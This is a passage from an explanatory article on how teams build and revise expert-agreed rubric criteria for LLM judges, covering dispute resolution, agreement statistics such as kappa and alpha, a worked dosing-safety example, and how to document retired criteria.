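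About half the queries were bad, so a high pass rate can't explain that figure. But Carter could read the judge's reasoning first, which may have made some of their verdicts match. Chrome for Developers recommends a similar shortcut, in which an LLM drafts the verdicts and reasons and experts correct them. This saves expert time, but a team that uses it should also have experts score some outputs without the drafts, to see whether they fail more outputs that way.

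### Who has the last word

Husain, who says he has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends letting one "principal domain expert" decide what is acceptable, because people in a company disagree about it and a single expert gives everyone a consistent standard. The term for this person on hamel.dev is "benevolent dictator".

Husain also warns developers against acting as the expert themselves or choosing a convenient substitute, such as their boss. In a small company, though, the expert might be the founder, and an independent developer may have to do the job alone. Teams that rely on their leadership should regularly check its assumptions against user feedback.

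Using one expert removes disagreement between experts, but that expert can still be inconsistent. Carter said that reading the judge's critiques revealed inconsistencies in how he had judged certain edge cases. Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10 percent of the outputs a week later without seeing the first labels. In a set of 30 to 50 outputs, that is only three to five. Even with five, an expert who changes their mind about one output in ten would still match all the earlier verdicts 59 percent of the time.

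With three or more experts, Chrome for Developers advises taking the majority verdict. A vote is quick and prevents one person's habits from deciding the result, but it only works if all the voters could have noticed the fault. Two engineers who miss the same fault would outvote a physician who sees it. Voting among physicians is safer, but the dissenter may still be the only one who knows about a particular drug interaction. Reading the written reasons before counting votes would catch some of these cases.

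Forum AI, a company that builds expert-based evaluations of AI models, combines several methods. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. Senior experts explain in interviews how they judge a set of outputs, and a small internal group turns their reasoning into written standards.
2. Other experts, mostly people who had no part in writing the standards, apply them without seeing one another's verdicts.
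3. A senior expert settles each disputed verdict.
4. If the experts seem to understand the standard and still disagree deeply, a larger group decides using the same guidelines.
5. If the larger group can't agree, it takes a majority vote.

Keeping the writers and the scorers apart is a good test of the wording, because someone who helped write a standard may remember what it was supposed to mean. The fourth step is also useful because it allows for disputes that are about values rather than unclear wording, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". The vote in the last step doesn't resolve these disputes. It gives the LLM judge a label to match, but anyone who later sees only that label can't tell whether the vote was unanimous or narrow.

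Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to mark ambiguous cases. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, guidance from another seller of evaluation tools, already recommends keeping ties and low-consensus cases instead of giving them an arbitrary label. In the 100-output example, the team would report 70 agreed passes, 10 agreed fails and 20 disputed outputs. It would still need a rule for counting the disputed outputs. For dosing, it might count an output as unsafe if either rater failed it, which would make 30 outputs unsafe. For tone, it might accept an output if either rater passed it.

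| Way to settle a dispute | Strength | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion | Brings out facts and readings that one rater lacked | The more senior or more confident person wins |
| Majority vote | Quick, and limits the influence of one rater's habits | The majority outvotes the only person who noticed the fault |
| One expert decides | Gives the team one standard and a fast answer | The expert's preferences and slips become the standard |
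| Keep both scores | Preserves real differences between qualified people | The team still needs a rule for making decisions |

Rank can distort a discussion in two directions. A consultant hired to check dosing may let a few borderline outputs pass to avoid an argument with a lead engineer who outranks them. Or the engineer may defer to the physician on everything. In the example, the engineer failed two outputs that the physician passed. If one of them gives different doses in two paragraphs and the physician overlooked the second, deferring would remove a correct verdict. Teams can reduce both problems by having everyone write down a verdict and a reason before they meet.

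A domain expert doesn't always make the final decision. According to Anthropic, the product team at Descript, which makes video-editing software, defines the criteria that LLM judges apply, and people periodically check the judges. That seems reasonable for a product whose makers know a lot about editing video, but it would be harder to defend for a health assistant.

### Changing the rubric or changing the score

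Settling a disputed score fixes the label on one output, but if the criterion caused the dispute, the same disagreement will recur in the next batch. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treat repeated disputes about one standard as a sign that its definition is ambiguous or its scale has the wrong categories, and they revise the standard. Once the standards are final, they adjust only the LLM judge. Otherwise a team could raise the judge's agreement by redefining the standard to match what the judge already does.

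Forum AI first used the process on AI models' answers about the news. Two experts who hadn't written the standards for judging sources applied them to a set of citations used to calibrate the judge, and then to a separate test set. Two experts did the same for the political neutrality of whole answers and, where an answer wasn't neutral, for the direction in which it leaned. The company's minimum was an alpha of 0.67:

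| What the two experts judged | Alpha, calibration set | Alpha, test set | 95 percent interval, test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Political lean (three categories) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

Only the criterion for source type is clearly above the minimum. The intervals for the other three extend below it, and the 0.69 that passed is barely different from the 0.65 that failed. A minimum is a reasonable trigger for a closer look, but 100 to 160 test cases are too few to separate two criteria this similar.

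Goldfarb and colleagues kept the political-lean standard while they continued to revise it. They suggest that agreement was lower because three categories are harder to agree on than two. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts agreed best on source type, which has six categories. Deciding whether a page is a scholarly article or a company's advertising may require less interpretation than deciding which way an answer leans.

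The neutrality figure also helps estimate how often the senior expert decides. If about half the answers were neutral, an alpha of 0.72 would mean that the two experts disagreed on roughly 14 percent of all answers. For those answers, the "expert consensus" that the judge has to match would be one senior person's decision.

Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) protected the reference scores more strictly in *SCICONVBENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether models ask about missing or contradictory details before setting up a scientific calculation. To check the LLM judge, they had one expert score 80 conversations. The expert first practised on five others, for which the team had already agreed on scores. Where the expert's scores differed from the team's, the team changed the rubric's wording but not its own scores. For instance, it tightened the description of when an answer earns half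 credit for partly keeping to the user's original task.

This rule stops a team from lowering its standard to match whoever is scoring, but it assumes that the reference scores are right. If an engineer had written them and a physician disagreed, the team would rewrite the rubric until the physician scored like the engineer. The rule is safer when the reference scores come from people with at least as much expertise as the new rater, and even then the rater needs a way to challenge a score. Five cases are also too few to reveal most problems. In the main round, the expert marked five more conversations as ambiguous under the rubric. Somasekharan and colleagues kept them and used the expert's best guess as the score.

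### Options for a criterion that fails

When the less expert rater lacks a fact, the team can add it to the criterion. Microsoft (2026) recommends this for LLM judges that check code written for software they don't know. Such a judge will pass code that looks plausible but doesn't work, so the criterion has to describe correct use. A developer scoring medical advice is in much the same position.

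Databricks' *Enhancing LLM-as-a-judge with grading notes* describes a lighter version. For each test question, an expert writes a short note on what a good answer should contain, rather than a full answer. The note gives the judge enough knowledge to check the essential points and allows for different good answers. But each new question needs its own note, and someone has to update the notes when the facts change.

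Forum AI's experiment gives some idea of how much expert guidance can add. Goldfarb and colleagues had two AI coding agents write their own rubrics for judging sources, with example answers but no expert labels. The resulting judges agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, while the company's expert-guided judge reached 0.79. Part of the gap comes from the test, because the experts defined "bad" and the company had also tuned its judge against expert labels. The written standards alone would probably have added less.

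Teams usually respond to low agreement by rewording the rubric. Chrome for Developers says a kappa below 0.61 means the rubric is too vague, and advises teams to group the disputed outputs, read the experts' reasons and revise the rubric to cover them. Reading the reasons is good advice, but the diagnosis is too confident. Low kappa can also come from a lopsided pass rate, missing context or a real difference in standards, and clearer wording won't fix those.

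Examples help when a boundary is hard to put into words. Husain asks experts to explain each verdict in enough detail for a new employee to follow. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the user to confirm. The expert passes the output but calls the missing confirmation a critical oversight in the critique. A developer who saw only the verdict couldn't tell whether the expert had missed the problem or excused it. Another expert might well fail the same output, so there is good reason to discuss such an example before putting it in a rubric.

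Splitting a criterion is useful when the criterion covers situations that call for different standards. Forum AI's experts sort requests by type, then apply the standard for that type. An answer that argues for one side is acceptable if the user asked for that argument, but not if the user asked an open question about what the government should do. With a single criterion such as "is politically balanced", each rater would have to work out this distinction alone.

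When a criterion depends on experience that nobody manages to write down, the team can have only experts score it, on a sample of outputs, while developers and the LLM judge handle the rest of the rubric. This takes expert time and gives less precise results, because a physician might score 50 outputs in the time a judge takes to score thousands. It is still better than having the judge precisely measure something other than what the criterion was meant to capture.

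A team can also report a criterion without basing decisions on it. Somasekharan and colleagues, for example, describe two measures as secondary diagnostics, and their LLM judges matched the expert poorly on both. One was whether the final description kept to the user's task, where weighted kappa was between 0.05 and 0.09 for three judges. The other was whether the model had explicitly warned about a contradiction, where kappa was between 0.14 and 0.19. But the benchmark counts a case as successfully resolved only if the answer also keeps to the user's task, so the first measure still affects the main results. A team should check whether any total score or launch rule uses a criterion before calling it "for information only".

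Retiring a criterion makes most sense when experts can't apply it consistently even after a serious attempt to fix it, or when another criterion already covers the same fault. Low agreement between a developer and an expert isn't enough reason, because dropping criteria on that basis can remove the checks that most need expertise. Sometimes a smaller change is enough, as when the ChatInvent team merged two kinds of failure on its weakest criterion.

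Teams can also keep a criterion that almost every output meets. Anthropic recommends moving tests with high pass rates into a regression suite, a set of checks that the team reruns to make sure a new version hasn't broken anything. This would have suited the criteria with near-perfect scores that the teaching-chatbot team set aside, once an expert had confirmed those scores.

### Revising the dosing criterion

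In the 100-output example, the engineer and the physician disagreed on 20 outputs when they applied "the dosing advice is safe". Suppose they now read all 20 together, with the reasons each wrote down at the time:

| Cause | Disputes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer didn't know what a product contained or how much of it was too much | 9 | Add a table of common products, their ingredients and daily limits |
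| The physician expected a safe answer to give a daily maximum, and the engineer didn't | 5 | Require the answer to state the maximum |
| The user left out a child's weight, and the engineer assumed a typical one | 3 | Fail any dose for a child given before asking for the weight |
| The engineer failed correct advice because it had no disclaimer | 2 | State that a missing disclaimer is not a dosing fault |
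| The engineer misread a number | 1 | None |

The first three causes and the misread number account for the 18 outputs that only the physician failed, and the disclaimers account for the other two. Rewording "safe" would have helped with the second and fourth causes, which led to 7 of the 20 disputes, but settling the largest group of disputes required facts.

The physician writes the table, and a second physician checks it and the new rules. This second check matters most for the rule about children, because physicians may disagree about it. The team then replaces the old criterion with three yes/no checks, which cover the limits in the table, the stated maximum and the child's weight. An output fails if it fails any applicable check, so each rater still gives one overall verdict per output, and the team can compare these verdicts with those from the first round.

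The engineer and the physician next score 100 new outputs from the same version of the assistant, without talking to each other:

| | Physician passes | Physician fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer passes | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Engineer fails | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (72 + 20) / 100 = 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.74 + 0.22 × 0.26 = 0.634, so

kappa = (0.92 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) = 0.78.

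The approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.64 to 0.93, compared with 0.16 to 0.63 in the first round. The physician failed 26 outputs, about as many as the 28 before, so a change in the pass rate doesn't explain the improvement. The interval for the gain of 0.38 is about 0.10 to 0.66. Agreement has almost certainly improved, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

The engineer now catches 20 of the 26 outputs that the physician fails, or 77 percent, up from 10 of 28. With so few failures, the true rate could be from about 58 to 89 percent. The gap between the two pass rates has shrunk from 16 points to 4. The engineer was more lenient in six of the eight disagreements, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29 percent of the time, so there is no longer clear evidence that the engineer is more lenient. There isn't good evidence that the two are equally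 lenient either, because the gap could still be more than 9 points.

Whether a kappa of 0.78 is good enough depends on the minimum the team set beforehand. It passes a minimum of 0.60 and narrowly misses one of 0.80. The team should also have the second physician score the same outputs, to see how close the engineer is to the expert baseline.

The six outputs that the engineer wrongly passed are worth reviewing, because each could harm someone. Suppose four of them involve a medicine that isn't in the table. The engineer can't judge these but can see that the name is missing, so the team can send any output about an unlisted medicine to the physician. In this sample, that would leave 2 of the 26 unsafe outputs undetected. But the team wrote the rule after seeing these six outputs, so the rule may work less well on the next hundred.

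Kappa also can't show whether the three checks miss a fault, so the physician should give a separate overall judgment on a few of the outputs that passed.

### Why the second sample has to be new

Rescoring the original 100 outputs would have been less work, but kappa would probably have come out close to 1 however well or badly the team had rewritten the criterion. The engineer and the physician already agreed on 80 of those outputs, and they had just spent an afternoon discussing the other 20, so they would have remembered many of the answers.

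The new wording is also fitted to the old disputes. At the extreme, a team could write a rule for each of the 20 outputs, such as "fail the answer about the cold remedy". These rules would produce perfect agreement on the old sample but be useless for other outputs. A table that lists only the products from those 20 disputes has a milder form of the same problem.

In Forum AI's results, alpha was lower on the test set than on the calibration set for three of the four standards. The largest fall was on state-controlled outlets, from 0.93 to 0.69, but Goldfarb and colleagues note that such outlets were rare in the test set, which makes the estimate uncertain. The intervals for the two sets also overlap on every standard. So the falls are weak evidence that the calibration figures were too high, but they show that a high alpha on one sample can drop considerably on the next.

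Chrome for Developers suggests a final check on 15 to 20 fresh outputs that experts have labelled. That many can reveal a serious problem but can't confirm a kappa value. With 20 outputs and the proportions from the second round, the interval for kappa would run from about 0.46 to 1, and the sample would contain only about five unsafe answers.

hamel.dev's guide asks for more. It recommends 100 to 200 labelled outputs for each type of failure, with 40 to 45 percent set aside for a single final test that should include 30 to 50 fails if possible. The advice is for testing LLM judges, but a developer who has studied the disputed outputs needs a fresh test just as much. At the physician's failure rate of 26 percent, a team would need about 115 outputs to get 30 fails.

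If a team keeps trying until a criterion passes, the criterion may pass by luck, even with fresh samples each time. A criterion that isn't good enough might have a 20 percent chance of reaching the minimum by luck. Over three rounds of small edits and new outputs, its chance of passing at least once would then be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Deciding in advance how many attempts a criterion gets limits this risk.

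The new outputs should also come from the same version of the system and the same mix of questions. Husain advises fixing obvious errors as soon as the expert finds them. This is sensible for the product, but it changes what the raters see next. If the team had fixed the cold remedy problem between the two rounds, the engineer might have agreed with the physician more often only because the hardest outputs were gone.

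The team can still use old outputs to see whether the revision has changed the physician's own verdicts, by having the physician rescore some of them with the new checks. A large shift in verdicts would mean that the team has changed its standard as well as its wording, so the pass rates from the two rounds would measure different things.

### What to record when retiring a criterion

Published accounts give much more detail about repairing criteria than about removing them. A record of removed criteria and why they failed is still worth keeping, because the people who remember may leave and a new colleague may propose the same criterion again.

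Suppose the health-assistant team also had a criterion that read "the answer sounds trustworthy", and that two physicians still couldn't agree on it after two revisions. A useful record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Wording | All three versions, with the dates when each was in use |
| Raters | Two physicians and one engineer, scoring separately |
| Outputs | 100 per round, with the version of the assistant that produced them |
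| Agreement between physicians | Kappa of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.18, with the full table of verdicts for each round |
| Cause | One physician rewarded confident answers, and the other rewarded answers that admitted doubt |
| Repairs tried | A new definition, then six worked examples |
| Decision | Both physicians and the product manager agreed to retire it |
| What nobody measures now | Whether users are likely to believe an answer that is wrong |
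| Replacement | A new check that the answer says when the evidence is uncertain |
| Reason to reconsider | Users report trusting answers that turned out to be wrong |

The tables of verdicts matter more than the kappas, because readers can use them to calculate a different coefficient or check who was more lenient. The disputed outputs and the raters' original explanations are worth keeping for the same reason. If a developer retires a criterion alone, the team should record that, since the next expert will probably want to review the criterion again.

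The entry on what the team no longer measures is the easiest one to leave out. The fault a criterion was meant to catch can still occur after the criterion is removed, and readers can't tell from a dashboard of green scores that nobody is checking for it. Recording the gap gives the team a reason to watch for the fault in another way, such as by reading user complaints.

Retiring a criterion can also raise the assistant's total score even when its answers stay the same. Suppose the rubric's weights add up to 10, and the retired criterion had a weight of 2 and a pass rate of 40 percent. If the other criteria earn 80 percent of their 8 points, the average score rises from (6.4 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.72 to 6.4 / 8 = 0.80. To keep its scores comparable, the team has to recalculate the earlier ones without the retired criterion and mark the date of the change on any chart that shows them.
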